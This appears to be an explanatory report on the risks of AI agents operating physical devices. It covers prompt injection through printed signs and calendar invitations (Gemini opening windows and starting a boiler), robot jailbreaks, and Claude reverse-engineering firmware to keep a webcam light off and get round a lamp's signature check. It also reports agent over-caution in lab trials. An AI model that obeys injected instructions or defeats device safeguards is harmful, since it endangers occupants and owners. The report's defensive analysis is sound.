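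The team also put printed signs in front of a small robot car while another car blocked its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other car and 92.5% with it off to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one example, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

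Both models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs in new scenes because it was better at reading them. If so, better vision alone will not make newer models safer.

The paper suggests filters that detect injected text, training models to resist it, and mathematically provable defences, but tests none of them. It also explains why two simpler remedies are limited. A household robot could obey only people it recognises, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers. A car that ignored all written text would also miss a roadworker's sign. The paper concludes that the agent must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

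That may not work, because it depends on the same judgement that the signs overrode. A separate distance sensor that blocked forward movement near an obstacle would have kept the robot car from colliding, whatever was written on the sign, but it would not have stopped the drone from following the wrong car.

The risk from a sign in the camera's view depends on what else the agent can do. If the agent can only describe what the camera sees, the worst result is a false description. If it also controls a robot arm, anyone who can put a piece of paper in front of the camera may be able to influence the arm.

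### Sensors that need little trust

An outdoor thermometer raises few of these concerns. Anyone outside can feel the temperature, and a weather service usually publishes it. The thermometer returns only a number, so its output can't contain a written instruction. If an untested agent misreads it, the harm is likely to be minor, such as someone dressing wrongly for the weather.

The same thermometer in a bedroom deserves more care, because its readings may help show when people are at home. Phones ask their owners before an app uses the camera or microphone, but the type of sensor is only a rough guide to sensitivity. Sensitivity also depends on where the sensor is, how often it reports and what other data the agent already has.

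How a reading is used can also matter. A heating system may rely on an outdoor thermometer to decide when to protect its pipes from frost. If the thermometer reads 8 °C when it is −5 °C outside, the pipes may freeze. Such a system needs a second thermometer or a weather forecast for comparison, but an agent that only displays the temperature still needs no special trust.

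## Why is changing firmware riskier than operating a device?

An agent that operates a boiler can only send requests, which the firmware may reject. Changing the firmware is riskier because the agent can then change the rules for rejecting requests.

Changing firmware creates four risks. The new program may lack the old safety limits, and other software may not detect the change. A faulty write may leave the device unable to start, which engineers call bricking. Because a manufacturer normally sends the same firmware to every unit of a model, one mistake can reach thousands of homes at once.

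### How a device starts and updates

When a well-protected boiler gets power, its processor first runs the boot code, a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. The boot code finds the main firmware, checks it and starts it. The main firmware then runs the control loop and answers commands from the network.

The check usually relies on a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte does, and signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. Many devices have only a checksum or an unsigned hash. These catch accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters the firmware can calculate a new value to match.

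An update on such a boiler might run as follows:

1. The old firmware keeps running while the device downloads the new version into a spare area of memory.
2. The device checks the new version's signature and version number.
3. The device restarts, and the boot code runs the new version on trial.
4. If the new version reports within a set time that it is working, the boot code keeps it. Otherwise the boot code goes back to the old version.

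A guide from NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, describes a similar sequence in which the device can return to a known good state after an error at any step. *Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, from the chip manufacturer Microchip, also describes a recovery copy stored away from the main firmware. This copy may be a cut-down version that can do little except fetch a proper update.

Cheaper devices may skip several of these steps. A device with room for only one copy of its firmware has to overwrite the program it depends on, and a power cut during an update leaves it with an incomplete mix of the old and new versions.

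### Limits that new firmware can remove

The boiler's firmware enforces the 85 °C limit by comparing the water temperature with it. An agent that rewrites the control loop to heat water faster could leave that comparison out by mistake. The boiler would still pass most ordinary tests, because it behaves normally until the water goes past 85 °C. Above that temperature, only the mechanical cut-out would protect the household.

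Hardware can also depend on firmware in ways that are easy to miss. Apple's early built-in iSight cameras had a hardware interlock that was supposed to light a green lamp whenever the camera sent pictures. In *iSeeYou* (2013), Brocker and Checkoway showed that new firmware could change the image sensor's settings so that the camera filmed with the lamp off. A program without administrator rights could install that firmware. The result applies only to the first generation of these cameras, which Apple used until roughly 2008.

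A school district in the United States had already captured more than 30,000 images through the cameras of students' MacBooks over 18 months, and the first sign was the iSight lamp flashing on. Some later cameras had the same problem, as Konovalov (2024) demonstrated in *Lights Out* by switching off the camera light on a ThinkPad laptop. An interlock is independent of firmware only if the firmware cannot change any part that the interlock relies on. The boiler's metal disc meets that condition, unlike the iSight lamp.

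Firmware can also control limits that prevent physical damage. Brocker and Checkoway cite a researcher named Miller, who changed the settings and firmware of Apple laptop batteries. Those changes made it possible to overcharge a battery until it overheated, which could start a fire.

### Changes that other software cannot see

Security software runs on top of a computer's operating system, while firmware runs underneath it. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* gives this as a reason firmware threats can persist and escape ordinary security measures. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove them, because the firmware is stored in separate memory.

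Altered firmware can report any version number, just as it can report a false temperature, so the version a boiler reports can't prove that its firmware is unchanged. A reliable check has to be one the altered firmware cannot interfere with, such as a check run by unchangeable boot code or by a technician who reads the memory chip directly.

The altered device may even act as a different kind of device. Brocker and Checkoway made the iSight camera act as a keyboard and run commands on the computer it was attached to. They did this from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate its programs from the real one. An operator who gave an agent access only to the camera would not expect the agent to be able to run commands on the computer.

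### Devices that no longer start

If an agent sets a boiler to the wrong temperature, it can send a new setting, but if it bricks the boiler while changing its firmware, the boiler may no longer be able to receive a correction. Regenscheid (2017) warns in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft NIST guideline, that a successful attack on firmware could disable a system permanently or until the original manufacturer reprograms it. In the expected-loss formula, bricking makes a timely correction less likely and repair more expensive.

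Changing firmware settings can leave a computer unable to start, as some laptop owners discovered after deleting files. A personal computer's firmware keeps settings in its own memory, and Linux shows them as files in a folder. On some laptops, those settings included data that the firmware needed to start the hardware and could not recreate. A command that deleted everything in the folder also deleted that data.

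In February 2016, Jones proposed a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that would block deletion of these files by default (*Preventing "rm -rf /sys/firmware/efi/efivars/" from damage*, 2016). The change exempted a list of well-known settings that were reasonably safe to delete. Jones protected everything else because working out which settings mattered on every laptop was impractical. By 1 March, Kroah-Hartman had also put the change up for review for version 4.4 of the kernel (*efi*, 2016).

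Jones thought the manufacturers still had to fix the laptops' firmware. His change prevents only accidents, because an administrator, or an agent with administrator rights, can remove the protection and then delete the file. Before the change, permission to delete any file on such a laptop included permission to brick it, much as the token in the PocketOS case included permission to delete a database.

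Attackers have also damaged firmware deliberately. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, they used default login details to load corrupted firmware onto Hitachi controllers, which most of the farms used. The controllers then restarted repeatedly. On other equipment, the attackers deleted essential files or changed settings.

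The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution companies could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped producing.

The same morning, attackers hit a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. This attack lets us directly compare operating a device with damaging what it needs to start. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers switched several Siemens controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. The operators reset the controllers, reloaded backups of their programs and restarted the plant after a short outage, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

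The attackers also damaged a WAGO controller that they had used to get into the plant by corrupting its partition table, the index that shows where a device's stored software begins and ends. A factory reset did not repair the table, and the controller still could not start. A partition table is not strictly firmware, and this is only one plant, but staff could not revive the controller, although they could recover from a hostile command within hours.

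### One fault in every vehicle

On 10 October 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis sent a wireless update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. The update was meant to patch the telematics system, which handles the vehicle's outside communications, according to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*. Afterward, communication between the telematics unit and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could be incomplete. That processor might then restart while somebody was driving, and the vehicle could lose power without warning. Electrek reported that some owners were stranded and needed tows to dealers.

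*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 24,238 vehicles and estimates that all of them have the defect. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints by 14 October. The manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October, and decided the next day that the vehicles had a safety defect. The Car Guide (2025) lists another 1,707 vehicles in Canada.

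Within a week of the update, the manufacturer had deployed an interim fix remotely. But FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), sent to dealers on 23 October, kept affected vehicles off sale because a final remedy was not ready. A later copy of the recall record, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), dates the interim owner letters to 20 November and still describes the remedy as under development.

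Spreading one fault across many devices makes the worst case much larger, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose a company has 10,000 boilers, and each action has a 1% chance of disabling a boiler. If an agent acts on each boiler separately and the errors are unrelated, about 100 boilers fail, give or take 10 or 20. If the agent instead sends all of them one update with a 1% chance of a disabling fault, the average is still 100, but there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail and otherwise none do. At 50 repairs a day, the company would need about two days to fix 100 boilers and 200 days to fix all 10,000.

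Manufacturers can reduce this risk by updating a small group first. If the company starts with 100 boilers and the fault bricks one in 20, the chance that at least one fails during the trial is over 99%. If the fault bricks one in 1,000, it probably won't appear in the trial, but only about ten of the remaining boilers will fail. Faults that appear late are harder to catch; for example, one that occurs only in freezing weather would go undetected in a summer trial of any size.

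### Five devices in 13 hours

None of these failures required an AI agent, but agents reduce the work needed to understand a device well enough to change it. In August 2026, Chaz Schlarp's *Everything I own, owned* described how he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the firmware and update software for five devices on his desk. Claude reverse engineered them, working out how they function without the manufacturers' source code. The machine work took about 13 hours, and Schlarp typed 98 prompts over two weeks of evenings.

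| Device | Machine work | Prompts | Result | Did he report installing modified firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Recording light stays off while the camera films | Yes |
| ASUS monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | Claude found the code behind an unwanted pop-up | No |
| Shure microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | Mute light can be on or off whatever the microphone is doing | No, existing commands were enough |
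| Elgato video capture stick | 1.5 hours | 10 | Working update tool | No |
| Elgato lamp | 2.4 hours | 10 | Claude found a way around the signature check | Yes, but it only changed the lamp's name |

Schlarp had found a change to the monitor's firmware but had not yet dared to install it because the monitor was expensive. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* includes the microphone among the devices with modified firmware, but according to Schlarp, making its light misleading took only commands that the manufacturer had built in. A permission scheme that restricted access to firmware but allowed all other commands would not have blocked them.

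The webcam's motorised mount tilts the camera down when it is not recording, so an owner who knew this could still notice that it was filming.

Schlarp is a professional security engineer who was working on his own equipment, so his results don't show how well a beginner would do. He also chose the devices, so the results don't give a success rate. But some of the work needed very little guidance. He started the analysis of the capture stick before going to bed and woke up to a finished update tool.

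Schlarp's opening prompt allowed Claude to interact with each device only in ways that did not change it. Four of the five devices had no effective protection against altered firmware, so they would have accepted Claude's changes if it had ignored this instruction.

Schlarp also worries about self-spreading malware that uses an AI model to work out how to infect nearby devices. He thinks this has been held back because attackers must reverse-engineer each model of device separately and need the hardware to test the result. An agent can now do much of the reverse engineering, and malware on an infected computer already has access to whatever hardware is plugged into it. This is a prediction, and he cites no example of such malware in use.

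### What firmware protections leave open

NIST's guideline, Special Publication 800-193, was finalised in May 2018 and groups defences under three principles. Protection keeps firmware and its important data from unauthorised changes, detection finds corruption, and recovery restores a good state. The firmware company AMI explains the guideline's three grades. A "protected" system meets the protection requirements but may be unable to recover fully. A "recoverable" system can detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" system meets all the requirements.

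The guideline is written mainly for personal computers, servers and network equipment, though Regenscheid expected it to apply broadly to other systems. It covers recovery only of code and data, and restoring a device's firmware does not undo physical harm that has already happened, such as a scald from a boiler's water.

Signed updates are the main protection, but a signature only proves who approved the code, which may still be unsafe. The Jeep update came from the manufacturer, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted it. Likewise, if an agent can send code to a service that signs it automatically, the signature shows only that the agent had access to the service.

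A signature check also has to be present, switched on and hard to bypass. The Hitachi controllers in Poland ran four firmware versions. Only the newest supported signature checks, and nobody had turned them on. Even if somebody had, the attackers could have bypassed them through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version. Schlarp's lamp had a working check, but it ran only when an update arrived, not at startup. Once Claude had found a way to disable that check, nothing else prevented the lamp from running modified firmware.

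Rollback protection blocks old firmware that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. The device stores a minimum version number and rejects anything below it. This does not stop unsigned code with a false version number. The corrupted firmware in Poland was labeled version 13.5.3.0, newer than anything the farms were running, so a version check alone would have accepted it.

Rollback protection can also hinder recovery. If the boiler raises its minimum allowed version as soon as it installs version 8, and that version is faulty, it can't return to version 7. The manufacturer can avoid this by raising the minimum only after the new version has worked for some time, but attackers can still use the old flaw until then.

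Keeping two copies protects against an interrupted or corrupted write, provided that the same command cannot overwrite both. It helps much less against firmware that starts properly and then does the wrong thing. For example, a version without the 85 °C limit would start, report that it was working and pass its trial. The table gives rough judgements of how well signatures and spare copies would have worked in the cases above.

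| Case | Signature check | Spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted firmware in Poland | Could have blocked it, if switched on and not bypassed | Could have restored the controllers, unless the attackers overwrote it too |
| Faulty Jeep update | Would have accepted it | Uncertain, because a vehicle could start normally and fail on the road |
| Deleted settings on Linux laptops | No help, because the code had not changed | No help if it needed the same settings |
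| Altered firmware on Schlarp's lamp | Present, but Claude found a way around it | No help, because the altered firmware worked |

### Repairing firmware, and who installs it

Keeping agents away from firmware has drawbacks too. Old firmware keeps its flaws, and NIST notes that some devices rarely or never receive an update during their lifetime. The Polish controllers might have been harder to damage if somebody had updated them and turned on the signature check. An agent could do the tedious work of tracking versions and preparing updates for thousands of devices.

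Agents can also find flaws before attackers do. Schlarp shared his findings with the manufacturers, who can fix the flaws for every customer. There is less evidence here that agents can repair firmware than that they can find its weaknesses. Schlarp installed two modified versions, one that disabled a privacy light and one that renamed a lamp.

Changing firmware can also benefit a device's owner. Schlarp wanted to remove a pop-up on his monitor that he couldn't turn off, and to update his microphone from Linux even though the manufacturer supplied the firmware through Windows software. Both goals are hard to object to, since he owns the devices.

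An owner can sometimes get the same benefit without changing the firmware. In *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude*, Schlarp used Claude to write a new driver for an 18-year-old touchscreen table and left its signal processor's firmware unchanged. A faulty driver can crash the computer, but the owner can normally remove the driver and try again.

When a task requires new firmware, an operator can let an agent draft it without letting the agent install it. Engineers can then read the changes, run them on a spare device and test whether the safety limits still work, without affecting boilers in people's homes. Installing the firmware can make a boiler unusable or remove its safety limit. Installing it on one test unit and sending it to 10,000 homes should also require separate permissions, because the possible losses differ so much.

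This separation has weaknesses. Reviewers may struggle to follow changes to compiled code, especially if the only explanation comes from the agent that made them. An agent also writes better firmware when it can test the code on real hardware, so operators will be tempted to give it a device, and some tests will brick the device. Konovalov built a test setup designed to survive bricking before he experimented on the ThinkPad's camera.

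The separation also depends on the device. If a boiler accepts only signed firmware, an agent's draft can't affect it until someone with the key signs the draft. A device like Schlarp's webcam doesn't check signatures, so anyone with the firmware file and a connection to the device can install the file, including the agent that wrote it.

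## What has happened when AI agents were given real devices?

Several companies and laboratories have given agents control of working equipment and published the results. Most of these tests measured whether the agent could do the job. Security researchers have tested whether an outsider can make the agent do a different job with the same equipment.

### The Model Hardware Standard

The largest group of results comes from the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic opened as a research preview on 27 August 2026. It began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a US biology research centre. Its drivers give an agent two basic kinds of command, read and write.

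Reading a live value is the second step on the ladder of access. Writing a value could be anywhere from the third step to the fifth, because a command can also set a calibration offset or a safety limit. An agent's access therefore depends on which settings the driver's author chose to expose.

An agent also needs facts that do not appear in code, such as the weight of a robot arm. These are often in a paper manual or a technician's memory. The user writes them into the driver in ordinary language or answers an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a heavy robot arm, whose maker could limit its speed or angles this way.

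The file is only as accurate as the description it is based on, so a file written from the sputtering machine's configuration would have repeated its swapped valve labels.

Laboratories already had ways to connect instruments, including the 2018 standard SiLA 2. *Model Hardware Standard*, a detailed review by the IT company noze, identifies the main novelty as a device description written for a language model to read.

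Agents can send commands through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or code files. Scripts in code files, like the one Claude wrote to align a laser, run without the model reasoning at each step.

By early October 2026, Anthropic had not released the standard as open source or published the safety findings it had promised to release with it. The company declined to give a timeline, according to NDTV Profit. When noze checked on 29 August, outsiders had no specification, licence, written security model or way to test whether a product complied.

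### A laser that recovers by itself

The most thoroughly documented result comes from QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency. A feedback loop, called the lock, corrects the small errors that temperature and vibration cause, but a large disturbance breaks the lock and stops the machine. The laser can then settle at a neighbouring, wrong frequency, where it is stable and looks locked. An expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

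Four specialists had already written a recovery script. According to noze's summary of the case study QuEra wrote for Anthropic's launch, the script succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) omits the 58% figure and says the script took two to three weeks to write, while noze and Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* both say it took months.

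QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Four instances of the model worked in a cycle. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the real laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of passes overnight, the script recovered the laser in about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time.

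The improvement came mainly from reading the instruments first. The old script repeated an expert's steps at the bench in a fixed order. Claude's version works out what kind of disturbance has happened and adjusts only the controls that could help. It reports success only if the lock signal has returned and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength, which rules out a laser that has settled at the wrong frequency.

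The final test covered seven kinds of disturbance, with 100 trials each, and the script had no information about which one had occurred. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). All five failures had the same cause, the condition of the test equipment, and the script correctly did not report success in any of them. Because the test system is in a working laboratory where people walk past, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without anyone deliberately causing it, and the script recovered it every time.

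No AI agent took part in the 700 trials behind the 99.3% figure. QuEra stresses that the finished controller is an ordinary program that people can inspect and that gives the same response to the same readings. The result is good evidence that an agent can write a reliable controller when it can practise on real hardware and engineers review every step, but it provides little evidence of how reliable an agent would be if it operated the laser itself. During development, Evgeny Ostroumov, the project's laser specialist, stopped the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong.

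A second experiment did keep the agent in control. The quality of the lock depends on 12 settings that affect one another, and the agent tried about 12,500 combinations while the laser was running. When a combination made the laser lose its lock, the system detected this and restored the previous settings. No combination made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. With the final settings, the laser kept its lock throughout an unattended test of about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost the lock about 30 times.

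The size of the improvement depends on the measurement. The error signal that the agent was trying to reduce fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, roughly a factor of ten. QuEra also had a specialist retune the laser by hand and compared the two tunings on an instrument that the agent could not influence. A measure related to the laser's spread of frequencies was 58 kHz with the specialist's settings and 21 kHz with the agent's, a factor of just under three. The two tunings performed equally well across most of the range, but the specialist had missed a resonance that his usual instruments did not show. The independent comparison makes the result more convincing than the tenfold figure alone would, because an agent can improve the number it is given without improving the equipment as much.

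The task also suited trial and error unusually well. Losing the lock wastes a few seconds, and the system can restore it automatically. By contrast, an agent that tried 12,500 settings on the boiler in the earlier example, opening the gas valve once for each, would use up an eighth of the valve's life.

QuEra reported two weaknesses, according to noze. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, and it often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps that carried only a slight risk, which left some experiments paused all night. The team preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough. That preference was probably right for a laser on a test bench, where a pause only loses a night of work, but an agent that paused halfway through heating a chemical might cause harm.

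### Laboratory benches

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to connect a robot arm, cameras, a liquid handler (which measures and moves small volumes of liquid) and a plate reader (which measures samples in a plastic plate). An agent then ran dose-response experiments, which test a substance at a series of concentrations. The experiments went about three times faster than before. Setup took about eight hours, while a supplier usually needs several weeks.

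The plate reader had no programming interface, only a graphical one. Anthropic says the standard does not yet work with such hardware, but the university's team wrote a driver for this reader anyway. An agent may therefore be able to reach a device whose maker never provided a programming interface.

During one experiment, the highest concentration was too strong for the plate reader to measure properly, and the results fitted the expected curve poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and ran the experiment again on a new plate. It accepted the second result without asking anyone. The correction was sensible, but it would have needed a person's approval if the plate had held a rare patient sample.

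The researchers also deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked the experiment in all six cases before anything moved. noze calls this the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the early projects, and considers six faults a small sample. Digital Trends credits the standard with blocking the experiments, so the test is evidence of how well the checks around the agent work more than of the agent's own caution.

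Genentech's experiment went less smoothly. The company used Claude to automate a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude had to find good transfer speeds for two liquids, and settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and about 10 for a thicker protein solution. Genentech's automation experts found these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

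Then the protein solution foamed. Bubbles change the volume that a pipette draws up and interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, so the machine reported errors. Claude treated the errors as a software problem and tried again in the same well with different settings. Each attempt stirred the liquid, which made more foam, as Buntz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. Claude may have retried because that is a reasonable response to many software errors.

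Staff explained that bubbles were the cause and advised Claude to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved it as written instructions for later use. In Anthropic's promotional video, a Genentech scientist sends Claude a document describing an experiment and Claude carries it out. Both accounts may be accurate, but a laboratory that had seen only the video might not have kept an expert nearby.

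Another partner's system handled bubbles better. Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated laboratories, had a camera pointed at a tube in a robot arm. When the camera showed bubbles, the system looked for other connected equipment and sent staff a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. The two cases involved different software and liquids, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that an agent may be more dangerous without a suitable sensor than with one, because it has to guess the cause of an error.

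All of these results come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and the partners it chose. QuEra announced its result in a press release that also promotes its computers. No outside laboratory has repeated the experiments, and none could check them against a specification that is still private. The partners' accounts are more believable because they include failures, such as the foam and the paused nights, but we don't know how many less successful projects went unpublished.

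OpenAI describes a similar test, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol calibrated a real quantum chip with six qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The model chose the measurements, operated the equipment and analysed the data, using written instructions that a researcher had prepared for each kind of measurement. This is also a developer's account of its own product. The system in QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* came from university researchers. It lets an agent write its own control code for experiments on trapped ions, but puts hardware safety checks between that code and the equipment.

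### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Fetch with employees who were not robotics experts. It randomly assigned them to two teams, only one of which had access to Claude. Each team had to connect to the sensors of a four-legged robot, write a program to steer it, track its position, detect a beach ball and finally make the robot bring the ball back by itself. The team with Claude got more done and worked faster. A runaway robot almost rammed one of the teams.

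Claude Opus 4.1, the model the employees used, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. The figures for Opus 4.7 are averages over three trials.

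| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks compared | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Each group had only one team, so the gap between the human teams could partly reflect who was in them. Experienced roboticists would also have been faster than either team. But neither point accounts for a factor of almost 19, or for the fact that an earlier model could not connect to the robot while a later one finished five tasks in 12 minutes. According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. A model's skill with devices can therefore rise sharply as a side effect of general training, and an operator who tested last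 year's model cannot assume that the result holds for a newer one.

Opus 4.7 still failed at fetching. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People steering by hand could do this with some practice, since they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. No participant had managed to program the robot to fetch the ball either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. The model did best on tasks that were mainly writing code and worst on those where it had to keep adjusting to a moving object.

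Andon Labs, a company that studies how agents handle practical work, found a larger gap. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock and colleagues connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a lidar sensor, and tested them on the separate tasks involved in delivering butter in a household. The robot had to find the right package, notice when the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until somebody had taken it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble planning multi-step routes and understanding what the people around them needed.

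Those scores are from October 2025, for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Opus 4.1 also could not connect to the robot dog, so 40% is probably too low for current models. Newer models may still fail in the same ways, however. Waiting for someone to take the butter requires little dexterity, but the agent must not treat the task as finished when the robot arrives.

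### Heating and cooling buildings

Many buildings already have networks of sensors and actuators under computer control, so they are a more ordinary test than quantum computers or robot dogs. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They judged none of the uses ready for the industry to adopt now. Three could be ready for trials soon, and 63 were suitable only for research. Four studies had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a working building.

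Almost half of the studies, 32 of the 66, were about simulating a building's energy use, where a mistake makes the model inaccurate but doesn't leave a real building cold. One system of four agents cut the time an expert needed to prepare such a simulation from four hours to nine minutes. In a rarer example, Office-in-the-Loop, a model chose temperature settings for a real office using sensor readings, heat maps and the occupants' comments.

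High scores did not always carry over to other types of equipment. In one study, extra training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model also worked on air-handling units it had not seen, but it needed separate training for chillers and for the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms. In another study, a group of agents gave different recommendations when researchers ran it again, so an operator who tested such a system once could approve advice that it would not give the next day.

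Neubauer and colleagues recommend trials in which a model sorts out inconsistent sensor names, helps staff find answers in manuals or explains what a conventional controller is doing. They leave fast control to conventional methods and consider autonomous operation by agents to be at the research stage. For the boiler, an agent would explain why the burner lights so often, while the firmware would continue to turn it on and off.

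The studies appeared between 2023 and March 2026, and peer review takes time, so most of them tested weaker models than the laboratory projects used. This may partly explain why the review is cautious while QuEra is enthusiastic. But QuEra also ended up with a conventional program controlling the laser, which is close to what the review recommends.

### Agents that follow somebody else's instructions

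Nobody in these tests was trying to trick the agent. *CHAI* used printed signs to show what can happen when somebody does. Prompt injection also works through shared documents and calendars, so an attacker can reach a device without standing in front of its camera.

A language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as text in the same input. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat a document as information, not instructions. The model still has to distinguish the two by interpreting the text, and a well-written injection exploits that. Ordinary software usually separates data from commands more strictly. A calendar program, for example, displays a meeting's title but cannot run it as a command.

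In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used calendar invitations to attack Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini could read a user's calendar and operate devices connected to Google Home. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asked about the week's events, Gemini read the title. The instructions could tell Gemini to wait until the user wrote something harmless, such as "thanks", and then use a device. In the demonstrations, Gemini switched off lights, opened windows and turned on a boiler.

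Gemini already had permission to operate the devices, and the owner could have sent every command it sent, so the attacker needed neither a password for the house nor a flaw in the boiler. This is the fourth step on the ladder of access. The boiler's temperature limit and mechanical cut-out would still have worked, but an open window in an empty house has no such safeguard. The user would also have had trouble working out the cause, because the window opened after a polite reply rather than when the invitation arrived.

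The researchers described 14 scenarios, including several without physical effects, such as sending spam and starting a video call. They rated 73% of the threats as high or critical risk. These ratings reflect how likely and how harmful an attack would be, not how often attempts succeeded. The researchers reported their findings to Google before publication. Google then added protections, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions and using classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected instructions. After accounting for these protections, the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

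A classifier can miss unfamiliar wording. A confirmation request still works in that case if the user reads it and it describes the real action. A user who has just typed "thanks" and sees a request to open the windows will probably refuse, but one who confirms 30 routine actions a day may not read the next request.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, which makes a low success rate less reassuring than a low rate of accidental errors. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

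1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attack attempt has a success probability of s = 0.01, the chance that at least one of n = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. With s = 0.001, it is about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and the defender may block the sender after the first few. By contrast, if an agent makes accidental errors in 1% of its tasks, that rate does not rise because someone wants the agent to fail.

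Robots have been a target since at least 2024, when *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al.) described using a system called RoboPAIR to get three robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful requests that the models should have refused. This was a jailbreak, in which the person giving the orders gets the model to ignore its restrictions, unlike a prompt injection, in which that person is usually the victim. The models in the study are now old, so its success rate is not a guide to how current models would perform.

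Newer models are not always harder to hijack. The agent at Carnegie Mellon ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the model that controlled the robot dog. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's own report about the model, finds it more capable than Opus 4.7 and more honest when it works as an agent, but notes some backsliding in its resistance to prompt injection. The commentary suggests that Anthropic had removed some of the training against such attacks because that training made the model less honest. A laboratory that upgraded its agent for better results could therefore have made it easier to hijack without noticing any difference in the agent's daily work.

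Anthropic points out that even a well-trained model can be exploited through badly configured surrounding software, tools with too many permissions or an exposed environment. Under the Model Hardware Standard, the agent also reads a reference file for the device. If that file came with a driver from an untrustworthy source, it could contain instructions to the agent as well as the device's weight and speed. Anthropic has not publicly explained how the standard would handle this.

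### Competence, resistance and intent

The Gemini attack required a competent assistant. A worse one might have failed to find the boiler among the connected devices or sent it an invalid command. An agent that operates devices well may therefore still be vulnerable to manipulation, and greater skill can make a successful attack more harmful.

A system can also be hard to manipulate without being able to do much. QuEra's finished controller reads only its instruments, so nobody can give it orders by email, but it can only recover a laser.

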